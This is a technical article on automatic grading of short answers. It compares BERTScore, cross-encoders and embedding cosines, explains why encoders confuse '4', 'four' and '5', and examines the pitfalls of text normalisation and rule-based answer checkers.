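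BERTScore (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) keeps one contextual vector for each word piece instead of pooling them, and matches each piece to the most similar piece in the other text. Recall is the average of these best cosines over the reference's pieces, and precision is the average over the candidate's pieces. The score combines the two with the usual F1 formula. BERTScore can also give rarer pieces more weight.

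BERTScore is therefore like token F1, but with partial credit for words that are similar but not identical. For the reference "people like foreign cars", a measure that counts matching words scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars". BERTScore is designed to give credit for pairs such as "foreign" and "imported".

BERTScore keeps the token vectors separate but still scores the wrong answer above the right one. With the same simplified vectors as before, "There are five apples" again scores 0.90. The correct answer, "four", has a precision of 1 but a recall of only 0.25, because three of the reference's four words have nothing to match, so its F1 is 0.40. If both answers are a single word piece, BERTScore is essentially the cosine between their two token vectors.

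A cross-encoder joins the reference and candidate answers, with a marker between them, and passes them through the network together instead of producing a vector for each. Each word in the candidate can therefore affect how the network represents each word in the reference. The network then outputs a similarity score. Risch, Möller and colleagues (2021) built a grader this way in *Semantic Answer Similarity for Evaluating Question Answering Models*. For the reference "40,000" and the candidate "tens of thousands", it gave 0.55, close to the human score of 0.50, while token F1 was 0. Like the other measures, it doesn't take the question into account.

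Comparing words directly seems to help most with new topics. Reimers and Gurevych tested both designs on arguments from social media, counting two arguments as similar only if they made similar claims for similar reasons. When the training data covered the test topics, the rank correlations were nearly equal, at 0.75 for the cross-encoder and 0.74 for separate embeddings. On new topics, they fell to 0.57 and 0.51.

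The slowness of cross-encoders, the usual objection to them, matters less in grading than in search because a grader compares each candidate only with its own reference. Reimers and Gurevych calculated that finding the closest pair among 10,000 sentences would take a cross-encoder about 50 million passes and 65 hours, compared with about 5 seconds for separate embeddings. At the same speed, a cross-encoder would grade 10,000 answers with one reference each in about 47 seconds. Separate embeddings still have an advantage when many models answer the same questions, because the program can compute the reference vectors once and reuse them.

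A single vector can sometimes distinguish meaning at least as well as token matching. In *CheckEmbed*, Besta, Paleari and colleagues (2024) compared long replies that looked alike but differed in meaning with replies that looked different but agreed. Whole-reply embeddings from recent models separated the two groups with little or no overlap, while BERTScore's results overlapped heavily. But BERTScore used an older encoder, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of pooling tokens into one vector. The replies were also passages rather than answers of a few words.

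### A cosine of 0.8 has no fixed meaning

Cosines from different encoders are on different scales. In *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, Tacheny (2026) scored the same 1,379 sentence pairs with six encoders. On a scale from 0 to 1, people had rated the similarity of 24.5% of the pairs at 0.8 or higher. In the table, precision is the share of accepted pairs that people had rated at 0.8 or higher.

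| Encoder | Rank correlation with people | Pairs with cosine of 0.8 or more | Precision at 0.8 | Precision at 0.8 after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet | 0.813 | 17.5% | 73.4% | 80.3% |
| paraphrase-mpnet | 0.861 | 26.1% | 67.2% | 83.2% |
| all-MiniLM | 0.819 | 26.9% | 63.9% | 85.0% |
| bge-base | 0.859 | 41.8% | 52.3% | 84.9% |
| e5-base | 0.864 | 82.6% | 29.6% | 84.7% |
| gte-base | 0.854 | 84.5% | 29.0% | 82.8% |

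The encoders rank the pairs about equally well, and e5-base ranks them best. But with e5-base and gte-base, most pairs pass a threshold of 0.8, including many that people considered barely related. For pairs with a cosine near 0.8, the average human rating was between 0.699 and 0.763 with the first three encoders in the table, but about 0.2 with the last two.

E5's low training temperature explains much of why it gives unrelated texts cosines well above 0. In the contrastive loss, a text whose cosine is 0.1 higher than another's gets e^(0.1/τ) times the weight, where τ is the temperature. That factor is 2.7 at a temperature of 0.1 and about 22,000 at E5's temperature of 0.01. A small difference in cosine is therefore enough to separate a matching text from the rest, and the encoder has little need to push unrelated texts down to 0. According to the Hugging Face model card *e5 small v2*, cosines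 between about 0.7 and 1.0 are expected because of the low temperature, and only their order matters.

A search engine only needs to rank texts by score, but a grader often has just one candidate answer and must decide whether its score is high enough. In Hugging Face's *cosine similarity very high for any pair of sentences*, a user of an E5 model reported scores of 0.79 for "armadillo" and "read", 0.85 for "beautiful" and "wound", and 0.82 for "here" and the random string "ajkshdk", so a threshold of 0.8 would accept even the random string.

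The baseline score for unrelated texts varies widely between encoders. For random pairs of Reddit comments, Liu and Shu found a mean cosine of 0.111 with all-mpnet-base-v2, 0.520 with BGE-base and 0.924 with averaged vectors from DeBERTa, a BERT variant not trained for sentence similarity. DeBERTa's vectors lie in a narrow cone, so the angle between any two is small. Scores for code also depend on the encoder. *An Approach for Embedding-Guided Function Reuse Detection in Embedded C Software* (2026) treats 0.71 as a strong match with BGE-small, but requires about 0.92 with E5-small.

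Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, proved that in some simple linear models the cosines between learned vectors can be arbitrary, and that in others they depend on a training setting that limits the size of the weights. Sentence encoders are not linear models, so the proof doesn't directly apply to them.

Calibration can correct the scale. For each encoder, Tacheny used 5,749 other rated pairs to fit a rising curve that converts cosines into human ratings. A threshold of 0.8 then had a precision of 80% to 85% with every encoder (last column of the table). The curve never reverses the order of two pairs, so if a wrong answer outscored a right one, calibration can't move it below. The converted values were less accurate on two datasets where people had rated the pairs under different instructions. A grader should therefore fit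 the curve, or choose the threshold, on a sample of its own marked answers.

BERTScore uses its own scale, which can make two sets of results look very different. *Semantic Text Similarity Estimation Across Diverse Large Language Models* (Parubochyi, Chmykhalo and colleagues, 2026) compares five language models' answers to 1,000 questions from the FAQ pages of 883 websites with the original answers. It also uses latent semantic analysis (LSA), which compresses TF-IDF vectors, here to 10 dimensions.

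| Model | Embedding cosine | BERTScore | LSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.606 | 0.845 | 0.644 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.593 | 0.827 | 0.626 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.481 | 0.828 | 0.503 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.451 | 0.825 | 0.466 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.420 | 0.815 | 0.457 |

BERTScore is high even for unrelated sentences, so the five models' high scores do not by themselves show that they answered well. According to the software's page, PyPI's *BERTScore*, good and bad examples get very similar scores when the encoder is RoBERTa, another relative of BERT. The developers therefore offer a rescaled version, (score − b) / (1 − b), where *b* is the average score of randomly paired sentences.

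In an example from the *bert score* repository on GitHub, the same texts have an F1 of 0.959 before rescaling and 0.759 after, which implies that *b* is about 0.83 for the large RoBERTa model, the usual choice for English. Parubochyi and colleagues don't specify which model they used, but if it was this one, their BERTScores would rescale to between −0.10 and 0.08, about the level of random pairs.

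Parubochyi and colleagues conclude that BERTScore is less sensitive than cosine and LSA, particularly for comparing models. The gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring models is six times as wide with cosine (0.186) as with BERTScore (0.031). But a narrow range alone doesn't make a measure less sensitive, since rescaling would widen it without changing any ranking. Sensitivity depends on how large the gaps are compared with the variation between individual answers, which the published averages don't show. Cosine and LSA also rank the models identically, and BERTScore differs only in putting Claude Sonnet 4.6 just ahead of GPT-5-mini.

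## Why do the scores disagree on "4" and "four"?

"4" and "four" share no tokens, so Jaccard and TF-IDF cosine both give the pair 0. They also give 0 to "4" and "5", so a correct answer in another notation gets the same score as a wrong answer.

The embedding score for each pair depends on what the encoder learned about numbers, particularly numeration and magnitude. Numeration is the link between different symbols for the same number, such as "4" and "four". Magnitude is the size of a number, which puts 4 just below 5 and far below a million.

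To accept "four" for "4", a grader needs numeration, the ability to match number words to digits. Magnitude, or how large a number is, is less useful because 5 is usually as wrong as 500 when the answer is 4. It can even make grading worse, because an encoder that captures magnitude well places "5" close to "4" and so gives a wrong answer a high score.

### Numbers that appear in the same contexts

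An encoder learns about a word from the words around it. "Four" and "five" fit the same gaps, such as "There are ___ apples" and "___ years later", so training moves their vectors closer together. The surrounding words seldom show that one number rules out the other.

"4" fits many of these gaps too, but writers also use digits where they rarely spell a number out. *Exploring Numeracy in Word Embeddings* (Naik, Ravichander and colleagues, 2019) lists the nouns that, when they follow a number, best separate the numbers 1 to 10 from numbers above 500. The list includes "%", "July" and "January" for Wikipedia, and "percent", "p.m." and "a.m." for news text. Most writers would use digits in both "4 p.m." and "5 p.m.", so "4" shares some contexts with "5" that it doesn't share with "four".

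Contrastive training does little to correct this, because an encoder can usually find a text's partner by topic alone, whatever the number.

Shah, Marupudi and colleagues (2023), in *Numeric Magnitude Comparison Effects in Large Language Models*, compared the vectors that six models, including BERT and GPT-2, produce for the numbers 1 to 9. The average cosine similarity fell almost in a straight line as the gap between two numbers grew. On average, a straight line explained 96.5% of the variation for digits and 94.1% for lower-case number words. These figures don't show how large the fall was, because Shah and colleagues first rescaled each model's similarities to run from 0 to 1. They checked numeration by testing whether digits and words show the same pattern, which is possible even if the vectors for "4" and "four" are far apart.

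### Early tests on word vectors

Naik and colleagues tested both properties directly, using GloVe and other sets of fixed word vectors. Each test is a triple of a number, its correct match and a wrong match. The vectors pass if the number has a higher cosine with the correct match than with the wrong one. The strict numeration test uses triples like (3, three, four), where the wrong match is the next-closest number. The broad test uses triples like (3, three, billion). In the hardest version, the correct number word must have a higher cosine with the number than every other number word does. The magnitude tests use similar triples, such as (3, 4, 5) and (3, 4, 1000000).

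The table gives the results for GloVe-6B, a set of vectors trained on six billion tokens, across the four vector sizes tested.

| Test | Magnitude | Numeration | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad: the wrong match is far away | 82–84% | 79–89% | 50% |
| Strict: the wrong match is the next-closest | 56–63% | 48–59% | 50% |
| Correct match against all others | 8–18% | 0–1% | under 1% |

On the strict numeration test, GloVe-6B did little better than chance at matching "3" with "three" rather than "four". The best result was 59%, or 69 of 117 triples correct. None of the ready-made vectors in the study picked the right number word from all the candidates more than 2% of the time.

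Some vectors did much worse than chance on the broad test. With GloVe-42B, which had seven times as much training text, the digit was closer to the correct word than to the distant one in only 10% of triples. This may be because words like "billion" often come straight after a digit, as in "3 billion", and so appear near the same words as the digit does.

Training on more numbers didn't help. Naik and colleagues trained one group of vectors on 56 million sentences that all contained numbers, and another on 56 million sentences that didn't have to contain any. The two groups performed about equally well.

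*Disambiguating Numeral Sequences to Decipher Ancient Accounting Corpora* (2025) describes DICE, a set of embeddings that Sundararaman and colleagues introduced in 2020 to capture both magnitude and numeration. General-purpose sentence encoders usually aren't designed to do this, so they must learn the link between "4" and "four" from text.

### Why stored information may not show in a cosine

A vector may encode a number's value even if it scores low on a cosine test. Wallace, Wang and colleagues (2019) used probes in *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?*. Probes are small models trained to read a particular fact from a vector. Given the vector for "five", for example, the probe should output 5.0. They trained each probe on 80% of the integers in a range and tested it on the rest.

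For the integers from 0 to 99, the typical error was 2.2 with GloVe and 3.2 with BERT, compared with about 30 for random vectors. Probes for number words showed similar trends. The vectors therefore contain information about a number's size whether it is written as a digit or a word, but an error of 2 or 3 is too large to tell 4 from 5 reliably.

Wallace and colleagues also tested a question-answering model that used GloVe vectors and had learned to reason about numbers in passages. When they replaced the numbers from 0 to 20 with words, its F1 fell only from 49.2 to 45.5. For the numbers from 21 to 100, it fell to 41.9. So a trained network can make some use of number words even when cosine similarity between GloVe vectors doesn't match them with digits.

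A probe can learn to rely on one direction of a vector and ignore the rest, while a cosine depends on every direction, with larger components counting more. As a simplified model, suppose a number's vector has length 1 and is the sum of three parts at right angles: one that all numbers share, one for notation (digits or words) and one for value. Let C, N and V be their shares of the squared length, so that C + N + V = 1.

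"4" and "four" differ only in notation. If the notation parts for digits and words are at right angles, then

cos("4", "four") = C + V = 1 − N

"4" and "5" differ only in value. If *r* is the cosine between their value parts, then

cos("4", "5") = C + N + rV = 1 − (1 − r)V

"4" is therefore closer to "5" than to "four" whenever N is greater than (1 − r)V. For neighbouring numbers, r is likely to be close to 1, so (1 − r)V is very small. Even a small effect of notation can then give the wrong answer a higher score, although a probe could still recover the correct value from the same vectors.

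Commercial embeddings also encode the values of numbers in a way that cosine similarity may not reflect. Davies, Nzoyem Ngueguin and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Do Not Embed Numbers Continuously*, tested the flagship embedding models of OpenAI, Google and Voyage AI on numbers written in digits. For decimals between 0 and 1, a linear formula could recover the values from the embeddings, explaining at least 95% of their variation. But the direction in which the vectors varied most accounted for only 3% to 29% of the vectors' total variation. This share would be 100% if the vectors varied only with the number's value, along a straight line. For a mix of positive and negative integers, the share was at most 44%, and the main direction reflected the number's sign instead of its size.

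Some of the remaining variation, which Davies and colleagues describe as noise, may still carry information about the number. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* that language models represent numbers in wave-like patterns that are almost the same across model families. A single direction can't fully capture such a pattern. Cosine similarity combines all of this variation, useful or not, into one score.

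Language models can also fail to use information encoded in their internal states. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked seven models of 7 to 8 billion parameters which of two numbers in different notations was larger, such as 5.7 × 10² or 580. The models answered correctly 50% to 70% of the time, while a probe of their internal states was right more than 90% of the time. GPT-4.1 answered 94% correctly, so the failure is much less severe in at least one stronger model.

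Skill at arithmetic doesn't guarantee other number skills. Mahendra, Spina and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Numeracy of Language Models as a Natural Language Inference Task*, tested 49 language models and found that large ones clearly outperformed smaller ones only in arithmetic, not in comparing numbers or converting them to a common form.

### A number inside a sentence

Candidate answers often put the number in a sentence, so the encoder also has other words to represent. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, tested 13 text-embedding models on such sentences. Their dataset, EmbedNum-1K, has 1,000 triples, each with a question about finance, a correct answer and a wrong answer. In one triple, the question is who owns over 15% of a company, the correct answer gives an investor a 20% stake, and the wrong answer gives the same investor 5%. A model passes if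 the question's embedding has a higher cosine similarity with the correct answer's embedding than with the wrong answer's.

The models averaged 54% across 18 versions of the dataset with different number formats, while guessing would give 50%. They averaged 62% for decimals such as 0.8, 56% for single digits and 50% for four-digit integers. Embedding models built from large language models averaged 56%, compared with 51% for BERT-style encoders. The models also did much better on "more than" questions than on "less than" questions, which suggests that they often favour the larger number regardless of the question.

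Most models did slightly better when numbers were written as words, such as "twenty-four" instead of "24". Deng and colleagues suggest this is because number words are usually in the encoder's vocabulary, while long numerals tend to be split into pieces.

EmbedNum-1K tests how well embeddings compare magnitudes, not whether they treat "24" and "twenty-four" as equal, so the 54% figure doesn't measure how often an embedding would misjudge that pair.

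In another experiment, which is closer to grading, Deng and colleagues wrote 1,000 sentences that differed only in the size of a shareholding, from 1 to 1,000. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, sentences with neighbouring numbers had cosines close to 1, which made them nearly indistinguishable. Bare numbers were easier to tell apart. In the simplified model above, the extra words increase C, the shared part, so notation and value both affect the score less. "There are 4 apples" should therefore score high against both "There are four apples" and "There are five apples".

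The same paper includes a probing test whose results can't be read as a measure of fit. Deng and colleagues trained a linear probe on 70% of the answers, tested it on the other 30%, and reported adjusted R² values from 1.01 to 4.98. Ordinary R² measures how well predictions fit the data and can't exceed 1. The adjusted version corrects it for the number of predictors, *p*, given *n* observations:

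adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²)(n − 1) / (n − p − 1)

Here every number in the embedding is a predictor, so *p* ranges from 384 to 4,096. If *n* is 300, which is 30% of 1,000, then *n* − *p* − 1 is negative. The adjusted value is then above 1 whenever the fit is imperfect, and for a given embedding size a higher value means a worse fit.

With *n* = 300, the highest adjusted value, 4.98 for MiniLM, corresponds to an ordinary R² of about −0.13, which is worse than always guessing the average. The value of 1.01 shared by several of the largest models corresponds to an R² between about 0.81 and 0.94. Deng and colleagues concluded that numbers are easier to recover from the BERT-style encoders, but these corrected figures mostly support the opposite conclusion.

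### Digits against number words in current encoders

In *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, Opitz and Michail (2026) used 24 embedding models to compare phrases such as "5 meters" and "five meters". They tested the whole numbers from zero to ten, plus one hundred, with metres, kilograms, litres and seconds, and concluded that the embeddings barely capture the equivalence between digits and words.

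Encoders differed in how well they matched number words with digits. Of the two examined most closely, the older all-mpnet-base-v2 did better than Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, except for one hundred. With all-mpnet-base-v2, "one" was much closer to "1" than to the other digits, while with Qwen it was highly similar to both "1" and "0". Qwen also produced low similarities between "nine liters" and quantities written in digits, and even the score for "9 liters" was comparatively low.

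Opitz and Michail present these results as heat maps, without a table of cosines or a count of how often the correct digit came closest, so a grader can't take a threshold or an error rate from them. Their phrases also include a unit, which marks the number as a measurement and gives the encoder context that a bare "4" or "four" lacks. There still seems to be no published error rate for bare digits against number words in current sentence encoders.

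The models were also only moderately good at comparing magnitudes. Opitz and Michail tested whether they place, for example, "2 meters" closer to "2.5 meters" than to "7 meters". The models ordered 68% of such pairs correctly on average, where chance is 50%, and the best reached 75%. Size made little difference. The three Qwen models, which range from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, all scored 69% or 70%.

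One likely cause is that embeddings reflect how a number is written. For 19 of the 24 models, similarity between numbers followed their spelling more closely than their values. In both models examined most closely, 2.5 of a unit was more similar to 7.5 than to 3. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) similarly found that language models' judgements of how similar two numbers are reflected both the difference in value and the number of character edits needed to turn one number into the other. This dependence on spelling is a disadvantage for "4" and "four", which have no characters in common, so embeddings can share part of the weakness of the word-overlap measures they are meant to improve on.

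Reweighting the embedding's dimensions helped only a little. Opitz and Michail fitted a linear formula to the absolute differences between two embeddings in each dimension, which raised the average rank correlation with true distance from 0.33 to 0.36. The probes used by Wallace and Davies recovered values well, but this formula can miss a value that another probe would find. A value may be spread over many dimensions, where positive and negative differences have to cancel out, and taking absolute differences first removes their signs.

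Cross-encoders, which process both answers together, can also give different scores when the answers switch order. Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus (2022), in *Evaluation of Semantic Answer Similarity Metrics*, tested the answer-grading model from Risch and colleagues. It scored "11" against "eleven" at 0.09, but "eleven" against "11" at 0.89. With a threshold of 0.5, the verdict would depend on which answer came first. Averaging the two scores gives 0.49, just below the threshold. Cosine similarity is the same in either order. Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus add that when the expected answer is a number, only the exact value should count as similar, "not a unit more or less".

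### Five pairs of numbers

The table shows what each type of measure can detect if the grader doesn't convert number words to digits first. The verdicts are for a question that asks for a quantity. The letter-pair column gives Jaccard similarity over character pairs, as before.

| Pair | Correct verdict | Word overlap (Jaccard) | Letter pairs | Embedding cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "4" / "four" | Same | 0; cannot detect the shared value | 0; no characters in common | May detect that both are small numbers, but does not reliably detect that they are equal |
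| "4" / "5" | Different | 0; correct, but the same score as "4" / "four" | 0; also the same as "4" / "four" | Can detect similar notation and nearby values, both of which raise the wrong answer's score |
| "four" / "five" | Different | 0; detects only that the words differ | 0.11; detects the shared first letter | Can detect that the words have similar uses and nearby values, but may not separate them clearly |
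| "4" / "4.0" | Same, unless the question requires a certain precision | 0 if "4.0" is one token, 0.50 if it splits into "4" and "0" | 0.20; detects the shared first digit | Can detect the shared digit, but the decimal format may lower the score |
| "4" / "IV" | Same, unless the question requires a certain notation | 0; cannot detect the shared value | 0; no characters in common | Uncertain; "IV" can also mean "intravenous", and the tests above did not cover Roman numerals |

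## What do lemmatisation, stop-word removal and number conversion repair, and what do they break?

If a grader converts "four" to "4" before comparing answers, the answers "four" and "4" become the same string, and every measure described so far gives them full marks. Other steps remove differences in capitals, punctuation, word endings or common words. Each step can also make a wrong answer match the right one, so it may replace false rejects with false accepts.

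### Capitals, punctuation and articles

Suppose the reference is "The Beatles.", the candidate is "beatles", and the program splits texts only at spaces. Jaccard is 0, and lower-casing alone doesn't help, because "beatles." in the reference still has a full stop. Deleting the full stop as well raises the score to 0.50, and then deleting "the" raises it to 1.

Lower-casing can damage a few answers, such as "US". The built-in English stop-word list in scikit-learn 0.18 (*stop_words.py*) contains "us", so a program that lower-cases the text before applying the list deletes this answer. Snowball, a project that publishes stemmers and stop-word lists, leaves "us" off its English list, with a note that "US" means the United States.

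Removing all punctuation poses a greater risk to numbers, because it turns "4.5" into "45", "-4" into "4" and "1/2" into "12". A program should therefore identify the numbers before cleaning the rest of the text.

### Stemming and lemmatisation

Stemming cuts off word endings by rule, while lemmatisation looks up each word's dictionary form. The table gives Jaccard scores for pairs of one-word answers, using the Porter stemmer, a common set of rules for English.

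| Pair | Unchanged | Stemmed | Lemmatised |
|---|---|---|---|
| "runs" / "running" | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "ran" / "runs" | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "leaf" / "leaves" | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "universe" / "university" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "4" / "four" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The stemmer doesn't reduce "ran" to "run" because "ran" has no past-tense ending to remove, and it reduces both "universe" and "university" to "univers". Lemmatisation links "ran" to "run" and keeps "universe" and "university" separate. Neither method links "4" with "four", because they aren't forms of the same word.

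The last column applies only if the lemmatiser is given each word's correct part of speech. "Leaves" becomes "leaf" as a noun and "leave" as a verb. A one-word answer has no context to show which is meant, so the program has to guess. The lemmatiser in NLTK, a popular Python library, treats every word as a noun by default, so "running" stays unchanged and the first pair still scores 0.

Even correct lemmatisation is harmful when the question is about the form of a word. If a teacher asks for the plural of "leaf", a lemmatising grader accepts "leaf".

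Lemmatisation matters more in languages with many word endings. In Polish, a noun's ending depends on the number before it, so "four apples" is "cztery jabłka" but "five apples" is "pięć jabłek". These phrases share no words, so their Jaccard score is 0. Lemmatisation turns both nouns into "jabłko" and raises the score to 0.33, although the answers give different numbers. Polish number words also change form, and lemmatisation helps here by turning "czterech", a form of "four", back into "cztery".

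### Defaults that delete the answer

According to its documentation, scikit-learn's TF-IDF tool, *TfidfVectorizer*, by default keeps only tokens of two or more letters or digits and treats punctuation as a separator. "There are 4 apples" and "There are 5 apples" therefore both become "there are apples", and their cosine is 1.0. "Hepatitis B" and "hepatitis C" both become "hepatitis". Larger numbers can also become identical, because the tool splits "1,000" and "2,000" at the comma and keeps only "000" from each.

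Changing the pattern to accept single characters fixes the first two cases. The new pattern still splits "4.0" into "4" and "0", so numbers need their own pattern.

Many programs also delete stop words, which are common words such as "the", "is" and "of". This reduces the penalty for answering in a sentence. "It is Paris" has a Jaccard score of 0.33 against "Paris", and deleting "it" and "is" raises the score to 1. But whether a short answer is correct may depend on a stop word.

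The stop-word list in scikit-learn 0.18 contains "no", "not" and every number word from "one" to "twelve" except "seven". With this list, "There are four apples", "There are five apples" and "There are no apples" all become "apples" and match perfectly. "There are seven apples" keeps its number and scores 0.50 on Jaccard against any of them. scikit-learn applies the list only if the user requests it, and the current documentation warns of several known issues and recommends considering an alternative.

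| Stop list | "four", "five" | "no", "not" |
|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn, version 0.18 | deletes | deletes |
| Snowball, English | keeps | deletes |
| Apache's short list for its Lucene search software | keeps | deletes |

Nothman, Qin and Yurchak (2018), in *Stop Word Lists in Free Open-source Software Packages*, compared 52 English lists and found that most delete "not". They traced scikit-learn's list to a research group in Glasgow but found no record of how the group built it. The lists in spaCy and gensim, two other popular libraries, extend the same source, so they probably delete the same number words.

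Stop lists can also treat "not" and "n't" differently. Several tokenisers split "isn't" into "is" and "n't", but Nothman and colleagues found only one list that deletes "n't". If a list deletes "it", "is" and "not" but keeps "n't", the answer "It is not safe" has a Jaccard score of 1 against the reference "It is safe", while "It isn't safe" scores 0.50.

### Turning number words into digits

A program can convert English number words by keeping two running values, a total and a group, which both start at 0:

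1. For a word from "one" to "ninety", add its value to the group.
2. For "hundred", multiply the group by 100.
3. For "thousand" or "million", multiply the group by that value, add the result to the total, and reset the group to 0.
4. At the end of the number, add the group to the total.

For "two thousand three hundred and forty-five", the group starts at 2, and the program moves 2,000 into the total when it reaches "thousand". The next group goes from 3 to 300, 340 and 345, and adding this to the total gives 2,345. The program skips "and" and the hyphen. The same steps turn "nineteen eighty-four" into 19 + 80 + 4 = 103, so years need a separate rule.

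Number conversion fixes only part of the problem on the apples question. This table shows Jaccard scores, and the last column shows them after also removing the words of the question, "How many apples are there?", from both answers.

| Candidate | Correct? | Unchanged | Numbers converted | Question's words also deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "4" | yes | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| "four" | yes | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
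| "There are 4 apples" | yes | 0.60 | 1 | 1 |
| "There are five apples" | no | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| "There are four or five apples" | no | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Number conversion alone raises the score of "There are 4 apples" above those of the wrong answers, but "4" and "four" on their own still score lower than the wrong answers. If the question's words are also removed, any threshold above 0.33 grades all five candidates correctly. Removing the question's words would fail on a question such as "Is it a cat or a dog?", because it would delete the answer.

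Converting number words to digits can erase the difference between two answers if a later step drops the digits. By default, scikit-learn's tokeniser keeps "four" and "five" but drops "4" and "5", so converting the numbers first raises the TF-IDF cosine between "There are four apples" and "There are five apples" from 0.60 to 1.

Some numbers can't be converted safely without more information, often from the question:

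| Text | Difficulty | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| "the red one" | "One" is a pronoun | Convert "one" only if the question asks for a number |
| "second" | It can mean 2nd or a unit of time | Treat it as a unit after a number, as in "one second" |
| "4.0" | It equals 4 but implies more precision | Accept it for 4 unless the question specifies a precision |
| "1,000" | It is a thousand in English, but German uses the comma as a decimal point | Fix one convention for each dataset |
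| "1/2" | It can be a fraction or a date | Use the type of the reference answer |
| "4-5" | It can be a range or a subtraction | Store a range as two ends, and don't accept it for a single number |
| "IV", "C" | They can be Roman numerals, but also a drip or a vitamin | Convert only if the reference is a number |
| "3 hours" / "180 minutes" | The numbers differ but the durations are equal | Convert both to one unit |
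| "about 4" | The answer may be rounded or a guess | Set a tolerance for each question |

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives this pair of durations to show that rules handle context poorly. Deleting the units would be worse than keeping them, because "3 minutes" would then match "3 hours".

### Comparing values instead of strings

A grader can also parse both answers into numbers and compare those, which makes "4", "four" and "4.0" equal without any similarity score. For a reference value *r* and a candidate value *c*, a common rule accepts the candidate if

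|c − r| ≤ t × |r|

where *t* is the relative tolerance. With *t* at 0.0001, this rule rejects 3.14 for π, which is off by about 0.05%, but accepts 10,001 for 10,000. That may suit a measurement but not a count. Counts and years need a tolerance of zero, while rounded measurements need one that matches the precision the question asks for.

Checkers for mathematical answers usually try several comparisons in turn. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tested one that compares the strings, then the numerical values with a tolerance of 0.0001, and finally the algebra, using SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics.

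Algebra is slow and sometimes fails, so some checkers substitute numbers for the variables. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) describes a checker that does this to verify claims while a language model is still reasoning. To compare n(n + 1)/2 with n²/2 + n/2, for example, it could try n = 3, where both give 6, and n = 4, where both give 10. It needs more than one value because different expressions can agree at a single value, as 2n and n² do at n = 2. For most short expressions, agreement on a few values is strong evidence that they are equal, though not a proof.

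The same checker separates "fails" from "not evaluable" and "timeout", and intervenes only when a claim fails. Graders should make this distinction too, because an answer that the program can't parse may still be correct. In Xin's tests, the three-step checker accepted 87.3% of correct answers and couldn't parse the rest, so sending unparsed answers to a second grader could recover them.

### How often rule-based checkers are wrong

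*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Huang and colleagues tested three such checkers on answers from a strong open model, using as the standard GPT-4o's verdicts, which agreed with people's on a sample of 1,000 with a kappa of 0.93. On four sets of mathematics problems, at least 99% of the accepted answers were correct, but the checkers accepted only 78% to 95% of the correct answers. On a broader set that included physics and finance, they accepted 35% to 58% of the correct answers.

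Many of these rejections have trivial causes. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers without changing their meaning, so any rejection was a mistake. Four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Xin scored each checker only on the formats it is supposed to handle, so the percentages don't cover exactly the same cases. Without the 2,000 reference answers that Xin made up for the test, the range was 57.5% to 88.3%.

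The lowest score came from one configuration of Math-Verify, a widely used checker from Hugging Face. In its default configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures. It accepted the fraction ½ but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop. Stripping that full stop takes one line of code, so developers should probably fix such details before adding more algebra to a grader.

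Xin also tried wrong answers that were off by one. Three checkers rejected them all, but the three-step checker rejected only those below 10,000 and accepted the rest, because its tolerance is relative. An average error rate would hide this pattern, and a benchmark with only small numbers would miss it.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, examined 226,000 answers that another checker, Prime Verifier, had rejected. Two language models judged 38.5% of them correct, and a manual check of 200 of these found only one mistake. The most common cause of these wrong rejections was ordinary language in one of the answers, followed by formatting and notation.

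The 38.5% is the share of the checker's rejections that are mistaken, not the share of correct answers it rejects, although the paper's abstract comes close to saying the latter. With the same checker, this share rises as the model gets more questions right. Suppose a checker rejects every wrong answer and 10% of correct ones. If the model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, the checker rejects 100 wrong answers and 90 correct ones, so 47% of its rejections are mistakes. If the model gets only 500 right, the share is 9%.

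Answers in words or lists cause the most trouble. In *General-Reasoner* (2025), a checker based on Math-Verify accepted only 22.2% of the answers that Google's Gemini judged correct, while a language model trained to check answers accepted 78.7%. The sample contained only answers that Gemini had accepted, so these figures don't measure how often either checker accepts wrong answers. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) also warns that Math-Verify may fail on unusual formatting and on problems with several answers.

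### String matching, text processing and a language model on students' answers

Students' answers allow a fuller comparison. For *Learning to Love Edge Cases in Formative Math Assessment*, Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues (2024) collected AMMORE, a dataset of about 53,000 answers from Rori, a mathematics tutor that students in several African countries use through WhatsApp. People checked the grades.

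To compare graders, the researchers removed duplicates and easy cases, such as answers identical to the reference and wrong whole numbers. This left 4,463 answers, of which 1,528 were correct. The language model, GPT-4o, graded with instructions alone, with three worked examples (although the prompt printed in the paper shows two), or with an instruction to reason step by step.

| Grader | Accuracy | Correct answers accepted | Kappa |
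|---|---|---|---|
| String matching | 79% | 39% | 0.44 |
| Text processing | 96% | 93% | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o, instructions only | 94% | 85% | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o, with examples | 93% | 81% | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 97% | 94% | 0.93 |
| Text processing, then GPT-4o with instructions only | 96% | 95% | 0.92 |

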